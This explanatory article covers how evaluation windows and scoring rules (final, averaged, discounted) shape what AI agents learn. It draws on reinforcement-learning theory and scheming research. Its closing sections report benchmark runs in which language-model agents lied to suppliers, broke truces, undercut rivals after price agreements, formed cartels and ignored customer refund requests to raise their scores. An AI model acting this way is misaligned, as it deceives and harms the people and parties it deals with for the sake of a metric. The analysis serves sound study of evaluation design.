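# How the time window and aggregation of an evaluation shape what agents learn to do

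## What is an evaluation window, and how are scores over it combined?

An evaluation window is the stretch of time whose events can affect an agent's score. Anyone who scores an agent over many steps has to pick a window and an aggregation, which is the rule that turns what happened in the window into one score. For example, a company could score an agent that looks after its software service on how well the service runs on the last day of the quarter, on average quality over the quarter, or on a sum in which early days count for more than late ones. An agent that does very well on one of these can do badly on another. The window's length matters too, since a rebuild that looks like waste after a week may have proved worthwhile after a month.

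### Agents, rewards and episodes

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes the standard setup in detail. An agent takes a series of actions in an environment, and each action affects what the agent observes next. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. For a language model working as an agent, the policy is the model itself, which takes in the text so far and produces the next piece of text, such as a reply or a tool call.

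An episode is one run of an agent in training, from a start to a stop, after which the trainers usually reset the environment to a starting state. A reward is a numerical score for a single step. The return combines the rewards from a run, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected return. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a beginners' guide, gives two common versions of the return: a plain sum of rewards over a fixed number of steps, and a sum over all future steps that gives later rewards less weight.

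A step has no standard length. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a step is one token (a word or a fragment of one) and an episode is one response. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a step is a whole turn, such as a tool call or a final answer. A hundred steps could be a paragraph of text or a day of work, so a window given in steps has to be converted to time before anyone can tell much about how long it lasts.

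### What fixes a window

The designers of an evaluation have to choose when its window starts and ends. Scoring can begin when the agent receives its task, or only after a settling-in period in which mistakes don't count. The end may be a date, a number of steps or an event. In *SALT* (2025), a method for training language-model agents on long tasks, a run stops when the agent completes the task or reaches a maximum number of steps, so the agent has some control over when its window ends.

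An agent may or may not know when the evaluation window will end. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, give the example of basketball, where a shot from beyond half court is the best choice only in the final seconds. A player needs to see the clock to time that shot. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that when a time limit is part of the task, the agent should receive the remaining time as an input. But trainers often impose a limit on a task that actually goes on indefinitely, because frequent restarts show the agent more varied situations. In that case the training score should include terminal value, which is credit for what the agent's final state will be worth after the cut-off.

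Evaluations also differ in what carries over after the window closes. Nothing does when a simulated game resets, but nearly everything does in a codebase or a customer's inbox. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), describes a toy case in which an agent can each day either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. The actions and rewards stay the same, but the best choice depends on the window. If each day is scored separately, taking the point is always best, whereas if one score covers the whole week, giving the points away is best every day but the last.

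### Training, benchmark and deployment windows

The same agent is usually evaluated over several windows, and they need not match. In training, the window determines which events feed back into the policy. A benchmark normally doesn't change the policy, but its window can still shape behaviour, because developers keep the models that score well and a model that can infer how a test works may act accordingly. In deployment, the window is the period over which the operator judges the work, which might be one conversation or a year, and the world doesn't reset when it ends. It would be ordinary to train an agent on hour-long runs, test it on tasks with a step limit, and then leave it in charge of something for months.

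The training window is also the hardest to identify. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (OpenAI, 2019) describes agents trained on a video game whose matches could last up to two hours. The machines playing the game sent data to the learning algorithm every 256 steps, or about half a minute of play. For much of training, the algorithm weighted rewards so that their influence faded over roughly three minutes. Any of these three lengths could reasonably be called the training window, depending on what one wants to know.

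For this reason Carlsmith separates two easily confused meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is whatever natural-looking unit people have chosen to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a chat with a user. The incentivized episode is the span over which training directly pressures the model to optimise. This span can't be longer than the training run. If training lasts from January to July, no update can respond to a consequence that takes more than six months to arrive. The incentivized episode may be far shorter than the training run, but it may also be longer than the intuitive episode, so Carlsmith recommends looking closely at the algorithm and running experiments before assuming that the two episodes match.

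### Three ways to combine the rewards

Write r₁, r₂, …, rₙ for the rewards on the n steps of a window. The three rules are then:

- Terminal scoring: rₙ
- Time-averaged scoring: (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n
- Discounted scoring: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ

Terminal scoring depends only on the state or result when the window closes. It is common in current work on language-model agents. In *AdaStep* (2026), for instance, the agent receives zero on every step before the last, and then 1 if the final state counts as a success and 0 if it doesn't. But a score given at the end can also depend on earlier steps. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses a single reward when the interaction stops, but defines it as a function of the whole run, so a judge could read the full transcript and lower the score for something the agent did on step three. This scores the whole window,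 and it can reward quite different conduct from terminal scoring.

Time-averaged scoring weights every step equally, and for windows of the same length it ranks agents exactly as a plain total would. The rankings can differ when the agent can influence how long the run lasts, since stopping early can lower the total and still raise the average. The average is also the natural choice for work with no end, where the total can grow without limit, so Murphy replaces the sum with the average reward in that case.

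Discounted scoring multiplies each reward by the discount factor γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1, once for every step of delay. Sometimes γ describes something real. Dewanto and Gallagher mention interest and inflation, which make money worth more now than later, and the risk that a run will end early for reasons outside the agent's control. If every step has the same probability 1−γ of being the last, the expected undiscounted total equals the discounted sum. In other cases γ is a mathematical convenience that keeps an endless sum finite and makes learning steadier. OpenAI adds that practitioners often want the undiscounted total and use discounting only inside the algorithm, to estimate how good a situation is. So a γ below 1 in someone's code is weak evidence that they wanted early rewards to count for more, although it may still affect what the agent learns.

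Language models are often trained without discounting, at least formally. According to *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), training that rewards only a checkable result at the end of each episode typically sets the discount factor γ to 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also sets γ to 1, on the grounds that a single response is finite. A success at step 5 then earns the same reward as one at step 50, provided both come before the step limit.

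### The effective horizon

At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so the agent is completely myopic. At γ = 1, a delayed reward counts as much as an immediate one. For values in between, the agent has an effective horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps. If it receives a reward of 1 on every step forever, its discounted total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which is what an undiscounted agent would collect in that many steps.

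| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Steps that hold 95% of the weight | Weight left on a reward 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 29 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 299 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2,995 | 0.90 |

Small changes in γ near 1 therefore change the horizon a lot. Moving from 0.99 to 0.999, for example, makes it ten times longer. A little over a third of the total weight still lies beyond this horizon, so the third column uses the stricter definition in Jan Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), where the horizon is the number of steps needed to include all but a chosen fraction of the weight, here 5%.

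A horizon's duration is its number of steps multiplied by the length of each step. The Dota agents acted every 0.133 seconds, so even with γ at 0.9993, their horizon was only about 180 seconds. No γ below 1 is safe for every purpose because, as Marcus Hutter observes in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, for any horizon, some task needs a longer one.

### Three plans for one service

Suppose an agent runs a service for ten days, and each day's reward is the service's quality on a scale from 0 to 10. Plan A keeps quality at 6 every day. Plan B takes the service down for five days to rebuild it, so quality is 0 for those days and 10 for the last five. Plan C puts off all maintenance, so quality is 9 for the first five days and 2 for the last five.

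The discounted score uses γ = 0.8, which gives an effective horizon of five days, and the weighted sum is divided by the total weight to keep the result on the 0 to 10 scale. The first five days carry about 75% of the weight and the last five about 25%, so Plan C scores 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 2, or about 7.3. The final column of the table extends the window to twenty days and assumes that each plan's quality stays at its last level.

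| Plan | Final day | Average, 10 days | Discounted, 10 days | Average, 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (steady) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B (rebuild first) | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| C (neglect) | 2 | 5.5 | 7.3 | 3.75 |

Each of the three rules gives a different plan the highest score over the same ten days. Plan B scores highest under terminal scoring, which doesn't count the five days without a service. Plan A scores highest under averaging, and plan C, which leaves the service in the worst condition, scores highest under discounting.

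Changing the window's length can also change which plan wins, even when the aggregation rule stays the same. If scores are averaged and only the closing date varies, plan C wins when scoring stops on or before day 8, plan A wins from day 9 to day 12, and plan B wins from day 13 onwards. Someone who ran the comparison for a week would therefore recommend a different plan from someone who ran it for a fortnight, though both did the arithmetic correctly. The start date matters too. If scoring begins on day 6, the rebuild does not lower the score, and plan B wins under all three rules.

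However, a longer window does not help when discounting is steep. At γ = 0.8, plan C still comes first over twenty days, with about 6.8 against 6 for A and 3.2 for B. It would come first even over an infinite window, because its bad days come after the days that carry most of the weight. At γ = 0.99, the discounted ranking matches the ranking by average at both ten and twenty days, and the two rules generally agree as γ approaches 1.

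### What a score makes optimal and what an agent learns

A rule determines which plan ranks first, but whether an agent trained under it would come to follow that plan is an empirical question. Pardo and colleagues describe a case where the agent could not. It starts in a safe state and on each step may stay, for no reward, or jump, for a reward of 1. The jump leads to a trap that gives a reward of -1 on every later step. In an episode of ten steps, the best policy is to wait nine steps and jump on the tenth, so that the window closes before the penalties begin. The score ranks this policy first whether or not the agent can tell the time, but only an agent that receives the remaining time as an input can learn it. Without that input, every step before the jump looks the same, and the best the agent can do is never jump.

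A model might also learn a goal that extends beyond the evaluation window. Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes. The model might learn to want exactly that, or it might learn to want as many coins as possible over all time. The second goal could earn just as much during training, and no update based on ten minutes of results would directly penalise the difference. A separate question is whether a model that has already finished training changes its conduct when told how its work will count. A claim that some window "encourages" a behaviour could therefore mean that the behaviour would score best, that trained agents have been seen to acquire it, or that an existing model adopts it when told the rules. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others.

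## When do final, average and discounted scores favour different behaviour?

Suppose an agent runs indefinitely and must choose between two loops. The steady loop gives a reward of 1 on every step. The slow loop gives no reward for 99 steps and 200 on the hundredth, then returns the agent to the same choice. The steady loop averages 1 per step and the slow loop averages 2, so time-averaged scoring favours the slow loop. Terminal scoring gives the slow loop 200 if the evaluation window ends on a multiple of 100 steps, and 0 otherwise.

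Under discounting, which loop scores higher depends on γ. The steady loop has a value of 1/(1−γ). The slow loop has a value of 200γ⁹⁹/(1−γ¹⁰⁰), because its first reward comes after a delay of 99 steps and the rest follow every 100 steps. The last column of the table multiplies the slow loop's value by 1−γ, which gives the constant reward per step that would have the same value.

| γ | Steady loop | Slow loop | Slow loop, as a constant payment |
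|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 50 | 31 | 0.62 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 117 | 1.17 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,903 | 1.90 |

So an agent that maximises the discounted score should take the steady loop at γ = 0.98 and the slow loop at 0.99.

### The critical discount factor

The two loops tie when γ is about 0.987, an effective horizon of about 79 steps. This is the problem's critical discount factor, the value above which the set of best policies no longer changes. A policy that is best for every γ close enough to 1 is called Blackwell-optimal, after David Blackwell, who introduced the idea in 1962. Here, that policy is to take the slow loop every time.

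A Blackwell-optimal policy always has the highest possible long-run average, but a policy with the highest average need not be Blackwell-optimal. Suppose the agent could collect a single bonus of 50 before entering the slow loop. The average over an endless run is 2 with or without the bonus, so an agent scored on the average has no reason to collect it. Collecting the bonus raises the discounted score at any γ above 0. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) proves that a critical discount factor exists in every problem with finitely many states and actions.

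Anyone with the full description of the two loops can solve for the critical γ of 0.987, but a learning agent starts without that description. Suppose the slow loop instead lasts 1,000 steps and gives a reward of 2,000 at the end. Its average is still 2 per step, but the critical γ is now about 0.9987, and at γ = 0.99 the slow loop is worth only 0.09, compared with 100 for the steady loop. In either version of the slow loop, the agent receives no reward for the first 99 steps, so it can't tell from those steps which γ it needs. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, make the general point that the necessary horizon depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which nobody knows beforehand.

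The critical value can also jump. If the hundredth step pays 101, the slow loop still has the higher average, but discounting favours it only when the effective horizon exceeds about 5,000 steps. If the hundredth step pays exactly 100, the averages tie, the steady loop wins at every γ because it pays sooner, and the critical value drops to 0. A learner with noisy observations can never establish that a payment is exactly 100 rather than slightly more.

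*Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) gives such a learner an algorithm whose chance of recommending the wrong policy shrinks towards zero as data accumulates. But the learner can be sure of eventually stopping with a recommendation it can certify, at any chosen level of confidence, only if there is exactly one policy that no single change of action would improve. A change counts as an improvement if it raises the long-run average or, where averages tie, the earlier rewards. In the tied version of the loops, neither policy can be improved this way, so the learner might have the right answer without ever being able to certify it.

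Raising γ until the best policy stops changing does not guarantee that γ has passed the critical value, because the best policy can change again at a higher γ. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example with two options. One gives an immediate reward of 1. The other gives rewards of 0, 6 and −8 over three steps, so it is worth 6γ − 8γ². The second option is better when γ is between 0.25 and 0.5, and the immediate reward is better below and above that range. Someone who tried only 0.1 and 0.2 would see the same best policy both times and miss both switches. They also construct problems in which the best of two policies switches as many times as one likes as γ increases.

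Grand-Clément and Petrik give a formula for a γ that is guaranteed to be high enough if all the rewards and probabilities are known fractions. The guarantee is very conservative. For the two loops, the formula gives an effective horizon with more than 13,000 digits, although 79 steps are enough. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026) improves such bounds for problems without randomness. In practice the critical value can be quite low. Dewanto and Gallagher estimated it at about 0.83 for a small navigation task, but found that it varied with the number of states and the size of the rewards, even among tasks of the same type.

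### The case against discounting in continuing tasks

Naik and colleagues go further and argue that discounting does not define a proper objective for continuing tasks, which have no natural end, such as routing internet traffic or controlling the temperature of a data centre. A policy is usually called optimal if it has the highest discounted value from every state. When an agent can store a separate action for each state, some policy always meets this definition. But large problems need function approximation, in which a compact formula, such as a neural network, chooses the actions. The network can't represent every policy, and among those it can represent, one may be better from some states and another from others, so possibly none meets the definition.

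For example, suppose that an agent alternates between day and night shifts but can't tell them apart, so it has to use one setting for both. Setting 1 earns 2 by day and nothing by night, and setting 2 earns nothing by day and 1.5 by night. At γ = 0.5 the discounted values are:

| Policy | Starting by day | Starting by night | Mean of the two | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
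| Setting 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.75 |

Neither setting is better from both starting points, so the usual definition does not determine which is best. Giving each policy a single score requires deciding how much each state should count. One could count only the agent's starting state, but Naik and colleagues object that this gives too much weight to the beginning of a long life, and that the agent may never see that state again.

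A more natural choice is to weight each state by how often the policy visits it, but then γ doesn't affect how policies rank. If the starting state is drawn with those weights, the expected reward on every later step is the policy's average reward, r̄. The expected discounted value is therefore r̄(1 + γ + γ² + …), or r̄/(1−γ). Since 1/(1−γ) is the same for every policy, policies rank in the same order as they do by average reward. In the table, the mean of the values from the two starting points is exactly twice the average reward.

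Ordinary discounted algorithms do not necessarily maximise the average. Q-learning, for instance, estimates the discounted value of each action in each state, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. With accurate estimates and a γ of 0.98, this leads the agent to the steady loop. One could raise γ, but Naik and colleagues argue that most algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1, and that nobody knows how far to raise it. They recommend maximising average reward directly.

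### Replies to the critique

Scoring from the starting state is well defined because it can rank any two policies, although the winner may do badly from other states. Dewanto and Gallagher, who see many advantages in average reward, note that discounted policy gradient methods, a common family, maximise this score. Naik and colleagues reject it because they think it measures the wrong thing. Whether they are right depends on the job, since the starting state matters a lot for an agent that starts over with each customer but very little for one that runs a power station for years.

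*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that a Blackwell-optimal policy can exist even within a restricted set of policies. But the result assumes finitely many policies and tasks of limited length, so it does not settle the argument about continuing tasks.

Bowling and Elelimy (2025) give a more radical response in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*. They doubt that a continually learning agent should aim at any fixed optimal policy, and they point out that nobody can reset the real world to measure an expected return. They propose looking at each situation the agent actually reached and asking how much more discounted reward it would have earned from there with a different policy. The agent's regret is the average of these shortfalls. Each situation counts equally, so early life gets no special weight. γ still matters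 because the alternative policy is judged in situations that the agent's own policy produced, so the cancellation described above no longer holds. The measure doesn't rank agents, since two agents will generally have met different situations, and Bowling and Elelimy accept this as a fair objection.

There are also practical reasons to discount. Dewanto and Gallagher explain that, when γ is below 1, each round of the standard calculation multiplies the error in the estimated values by at most γ, so the estimates converge. Without discounting, the basic calculation may not converge. Discounting also makes estimates less noisy, but adds some bias. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) endorse the critique and report that their average-reward method beat discounted ones on continuing tasks. But they note that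 convergence usually requires an environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other. An environment where the agent can permanently delete a customer's records doesn't meet that condition.

The critique seems stronger as a claim about what to measure than as a reason never to discount inside an algorithm. Naik and colleagues leave open that discounting could be part of a method for maximising average reward.

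### When the two scores converge

In a problem with finitely many states, the discounted score of any fixed policy, multiplied by 1−γ, approaches the policy's long-run average as γ approaches 1. In the last column of the loops table, this product rises from 0.62 to 1.90, approaching its limit of 2. Once γ passes the critical value, the best discounted policy also has the best average.

One could instead keep the discounting rule fixed and compute the scores at later and later points in the agent's life. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* proves that the discounted score of future rewards and the average of past rewards then approach the same number, provided that both converge. They don't always converge: if rewards alternate between 1 and 0, the average approaches 0.5, but at γ = 0.9 the discounted score (again multiplied by 1−γ) keeps alternating between about 0.53 and 0.47, depending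 on which reward comes next.

The gap between the average and discounted scores can be much larger. Suppose an agent has one good day, two bad days, three good days, four bad days, and so on. The average still approaches 0.5. But an effective horizon of fixed length will eventually fit inside a single run of good or bad days, so the discounted score swings between nearly 1 and nearly 0. Hutter's remedy is to discount by the agent's age, for example with a weight of 1/(k(k+1)) on day k. The horizon then grows as the agent gets older, and the discounted score also settles at 0.5. The average can fail to settle too. If each run is twice as long as the last, it keeps moving between one third and two thirds.

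### Endless postponement

An average over an infinite window is unaffected by anything that happens in a finite stretch of time. An agent could sit idle for a million steps before entering the slow loop, and its long-run average would still be 2. Never starting would lower the average to 0, but waiting one more step never lowers it. In a finite window, delay does lower the average. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that idles for the first 100 collects nine rewards instead of ten and averages 1.8.

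Hutter describes an agent that can collect a single reward whenever it likes. The reward is (k−1)/k if the agent collects it on step k, so it is 0.5 on step 2, 0.9 on step 10 and 0.99 on step 100. If the evaluation window closes on a known step, the best plan is to collect on that step. As the window grows, the best time to collect moves later, and in the limit the agent never collects at all. Averaging over infinite time doesn't correct this, because a single reward adds nothing to the average. The agent scores 0 whether it collects on step 10, on step 1,000 or never.

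Discounting makes the agent eventually claim the payment, because the next increase becomes too small to justify another step of delay. The best time to claim is step 10 or 11 (a tie) at γ = 0.99, step 32 at γ = 0.999, and step 100 or 101 at γ = 0.9999. The best step keeps getting later as γ approaches 1, so this problem has no critical discount factor. One has been proven to exist in finite problems, but the payment here depends on a step count that can grow without limit.

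### Plans that hold and plans that keep changing

An agent whose window moves forward with it can put off claiming the same payment forever. Suppose that on every step the agent plans only for that step and the next. On step 10 it could claim 0.9, or wait and claim about 0.909 on step 11, so it plans to wait one step and then claim. On step 11 the window has moved to include step 12, when the payment is larger again, so the agent waits again, and the same happens on every later step. If the window instead closes on a fixed step, the plan made on step 1 is still the best plan on every later step.

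*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) identifies which scoring rules avoid this problem. A rule is time-consistent if the agent never has a reason to abandon its earlier plan merely because time has passed. This holds exactly when the passage of time multiplies the weights on all remaining rewards by the same number. Exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward's weight by γ for each step of delay, meets this condition because each step forward in time multiplies the weight on every future reward by 1/γ, so their relative weights stay the same. It is the only consistent rule if the weights depend only on how far away a reward is, but there are others if the weights depend on the calendar date or the agent's age, as they do with a fixed closing date.

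People often break this condition. Many prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but after 30 days they would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Dividing each reward by one plus its delay in days produces this reversal. At first the $100 is worth about 3.23 and the $110 about 3.44, but 30 days later they are worth 100 and 55.

Small departures from consistency, such as those caused by rounding errors in γ, do little damage, and Lattimore and Hutter prove a limit on the loss. They also observe that game-playing programs often search a fixed number of moves ahead, which is a moving window, and seldom have serious trouble, presumably because in most games a player can't keep gaining slightly more by waiting. Maintenance work may be more of a problem, because an agent that always plans for the next 30 days could keep finding it best to start a big repair next week.

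### Discounting as a chance of stopping

Exponential discounting is equivalent to a constant chance of stopping because the probabilities of continuing after each step multiply. If the run ends with probability 1−γ after each step, it has to continue t−1 times for the agent to collect the reward on step t. The probability of that is γᵗ⁻¹, which is the weight that discounting puts on that reward. The expected length of the run is 1/(1−γ) steps, the effective horizon.

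A constant chance of stopping after each step explains the switch between the loops. If that chance is 2%, an agent in the slow loop has a 13.5% chance of reaching its first reward, which makes the reward worth 27 in expectation. The steady loop is worth 43 over the same hundred steps. If the chance of stopping is 1%, the slow loop's first reward is worth 74 and the steady loop is worth 63. The constant chance also explains why plans stay consistent, since an agent that has survived so far faces the same prospects as it did at the start.

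The equivalence between discounting and random stopping holds only if the chance of stopping is constant and outside the agent's control. Dewanto and Gallagher caution that a single γ may be inaccurate when termination depends on the agent's state or actions. For example, if an operator is more likely to shut an agent down after an outage, avoiding outages has the extra value of making shutdown less likely, which a constant γ doesn't account for.

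Random closing dates also connect the three scoring rules. Suppose an evaluator scores only the reward on the closing step, and the agent can't know or influence when that step will come. If every step in the window is equally likely to be the closing step, the expected score is the time average. If the run has the same probability, 1−γ, of closing after each step, the expected score is the discounted sum multiplied by 1−γ. So an evaluator who can only inspect the final state could still reward good work throughout the run by making the inspection date unpredictable.

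### Scoring every choice or only the last one

In the examples so far, the agent's rewards were fixed and only the scoring changed. Scoring also affects how much an agent should explore to find out what works. The standard model is the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, or arms, whose average payoffs it doesn't know. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, compare two ways of scoring the learner. Cumulative regret is the gap between the best arm's average payoff and the chosen arm's, summed over all n rounds. Simple regret is the same gap for a single arm that the learner recommends after the n rounds.

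Product trials illustrate the difference between cumulative and simple regret. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, every wrong choice harms a patient, so cumulative regret is the right measure. A company testing formulas for a face cream mostly cares which one it ends up selling, and a poor formula does little harm during testing, so simple regret is the better measure.

A learner can't do as well as possible on both. If its cumulative regret is very low, its simple regret has to be higher than it could have been. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), a survey, gives the bound in a short form, where C is a positive constant:

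simple regret ≥ exp(−C × cumulative regret)

Low cumulative regret requires the learner to give up quickly on arms that look bad, and sometimes the best arm looks bad at first. An arm that succeeds half the time will fail on its first five tries in 1 case out of 32. A learner that drops it at that point may never discover the mistake. The chance that the arm fails 50 times in a row is less than one in a quadrillion, but trying every arm 50 times, including the poor ones, adds a lot of regret if every round counts.

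The gap becomes very large in long trials. The best algorithms for cumulative regret try each inferior arm a number of times that grows only with the logarithm of n, so the theorem implies that their simple regret can fall no faster than some power of n. A learner that tries all the arms equally often has a simple regret that falls exponentially, but its cumulative regret grows in proportion to n. With three arms that succeed 60%, 50% and 40% of the time, trying each arm 100 times yields 30 fewer expected successes than always choosing the best, and trying each 1,000 times yields 300 fewer.

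The theorem covers three or more arms that either succeed or fail, with different success rates that are all below 100%. It guarantees the bound only for some ordering of the arms, since a learner could always pick the best one by luck. Bubeck and colleagues also show that, when n is small or moderate, a strategy built for low cumulative regret can make better final recommendations than equal testing, because it uses more of its limited tries on the strongest candidates. Low cumulative regret also guarantees a reasonable final choice if the learner recommends each arm with a probability equal to its share of the tries, because the expected simple regret then equals the expected cumulative regret divided by n.

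## What do agents do when only the final result counts?

An agent under terminal scoring can take any route, like a learner judged only on its last recommendation, because any two routes to the same final state earn the same score. So the five days without a service don't lower plan B's score. An agent can also harm people along the way without lowering its score, as long as the harm doesn't affect what the evaluator measures at the end.

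Some final measurements do carry a record of earlier steps. If a business starts with B₀ in cash and its cash changes by cₜ on day t, its closing balance is

Bₙ = B₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

A dollar lost in week two still lowers the cash balance at the end of the run. So if runs are equally long, final cash ranks agents in the same order as average daily cash flow. The score leaves out anything that hasn't affected the cash balance by then, such as a refund the agent owes but never pays, or unsold drinks in a storeroom.

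### One score for hundreds of actions

A final score shows how well a run went, but not which actions were responsible. Working that out is called credit assignment. One common method runs the agent several times on the same task and compares each run's score with the group's average. Training then makes every action in an above-average run more likely, and every action in a below-average run less likely. If an above-average run of 200 actions includes ten blunders, training reinforces the blunders too.

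The errors tend to cancel over enough runs, since blunders turn up more often in failures, but the number needed can be very large. If an agent succeeds half the time and one choice raises its chance of success to 51%, detecting that difference at two standard errors takes about 20,000 runs with the choice and 20,000 without it.

Early in training, the scores may not differ at all. If success requires ten correct decisions in a row and the agent gets each one right half the time, it succeeds in one run out of 1,024. A group of eight runs will contain no success 99% of the time. All eight scores are then zero, so no run beats the average and the agent learns nothing from the group.

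Some algorithms also train a second network to predict the final score from each intermediate state. An action that moves the prediction from 40% to 55% gets credit for the 15-point increase. This helps a lot when the predictions are good, but the second network has to learn from the same scarce final scores. Another remedy is to reward the agent before the end, which has side effects.

In *RAGEN*, Zihan Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on simple multi-step games, using one score for the whole run. The models often improved at first, then settled into repeating the same reasoning phrases. The scores of different runs became nearly identical, the training updates became erratic, and performance collapsed, a pattern the paper calls the "echo trap". Training on the starting situations where scores varied most delayed or prevented the collapse. This is one study of small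 models, and it did not isolate final scoring as the cause. But the result fits the arithmetic above, since there is little left to learn from when every run scores the same.

### Two simulated businesses

The longest tests of language-model agents with a final score are business simulations. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, built one called *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). The agent runs a vending machine by finding suppliers, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The second version adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who ask for refunds.

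*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) is a larger simulation in which an agent runs a subscription-software company. The agent uses 34 tools and a company database to serve 26 groups of potential customers, whose budgets and standards it can't see directly. The company often incurs costs immediately, while the resulting revenue or loss of customers can take weeks to appear. If cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends.

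| | Vending-Bench | Vending-Bench 2 | CEO-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Up to 2,000 messages | One simulated year | 500 simulated days |
| Starting cash | $500 | $500 | $1 million |
| Score | Cash plus unsold stock | Closing money balance | Closing cash |
| Headline figure | Mean of five runs | Mean of five runs | Best of three runs |
| Top model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $2,218 | Claude Opus 5, $11,182 (July 2026) | Claude Fable 5, $12.6 million |
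| Comparison | One person, $844 | Strong human strategy, about $63,000 (estimate) | Fixed rules, $15.8 million |

Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard, attributes the $63,000 estimate to Andon Labs. The fixed rules in CEO-Bench use no language model. They keep prices constant and focus on a few customer groups. But Chen and colleagues chose the exact settings by trying many in the simulator, help the models did not get.

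How an evaluator combines several runs also affects which strategies it rewards. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished its best CEO-Bench run with $11.3 million, close to the top, but went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. If a bankruptcy counts as zero, its mean across the three runs is about $3.8 million. Qwen 3.7 Max survived all three runs but never finished with more than $365,000. Reporting the best run favours a bold strategy that usually fails, and an owner with only one company might not want that strategy.

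Chen and colleagues also shortened the simulation to 50 days and told the models to maximise cash over that period. No model finished above its starting balance. They conclude that most models are weak at coordinating decisions even towards a short-term goal. That may be right, but a new company with delayed revenue might have little chance of making a profit in 50 days. The closing balance also doesn't show whether the models cut their long-term investment when the window shrank, which would be more useful to know.

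### Invented bids, broken truces and unpaid refunds

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 set the Vending-Bench 2 record while running a vending machine alone. In Vending-Bench Arena, Andon Labs' competitive version, each agent runs its own machine and can email, trade with and pay the others. TechFeed reports that GPT-5.6 Sol won the July 2026 Arena round with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

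TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports Andon Labs' finding that Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers. It also broke 11 truces with rival agents, while GPT broke two and Kimi broke one. Over six Arena runs it paid customers $8.54 in refunds, and in one run it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens with no clear penalty. The agents could report misconduct to management, but every report got the same automatic reply and led to no action.

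GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds over the same six runs, but it also double-crossed its rivals. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted by Reece (2026), Sol persuaded the other agents to sell drinks for at least $2.15 a bottle, when all of them were paying $1.50. Once they had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) explains that Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option. Suppose they want 300 bottles and three sellers split the sales evenly at $2.15, each making $65 in profit. If one drops its price to $2.14 and takes every sale, it makes $192. Breaking its promise lowers that seller's final score only if the other agents retaliate enough before the year ends.

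Earlier Claude models behaved in similar ways. According to Claude World, Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, and got a 40% price cut. It had actually been buying from competitors. In its year-end review, Opus 4.6 listed avoiding refunds among its successful strategies. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a lower rival quote and planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock. In another set of simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

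It's much less clear that misconduct made the balances high. Sol paid far more in refunds than Opus 5 and still beat it, and $655 over six runs is only about $109 a run. Fable 5 did worse than the older Opus 4.7 on Vending-Bench 2 and finished last of three in the Arena. Opus 4.8 dropped most of the deception and earned less, but Andon Labs attributes its poor results to more ordinary failures, such as sending about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did and leaving its machine mostly empty.

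### Told the score, not trained on it

Andon Labs told these models to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance after a year, but did not train any of them on their vending results. The runs therefore show how the models behave when given that goal, not what a model would learn if its developer trained it on closing balances.

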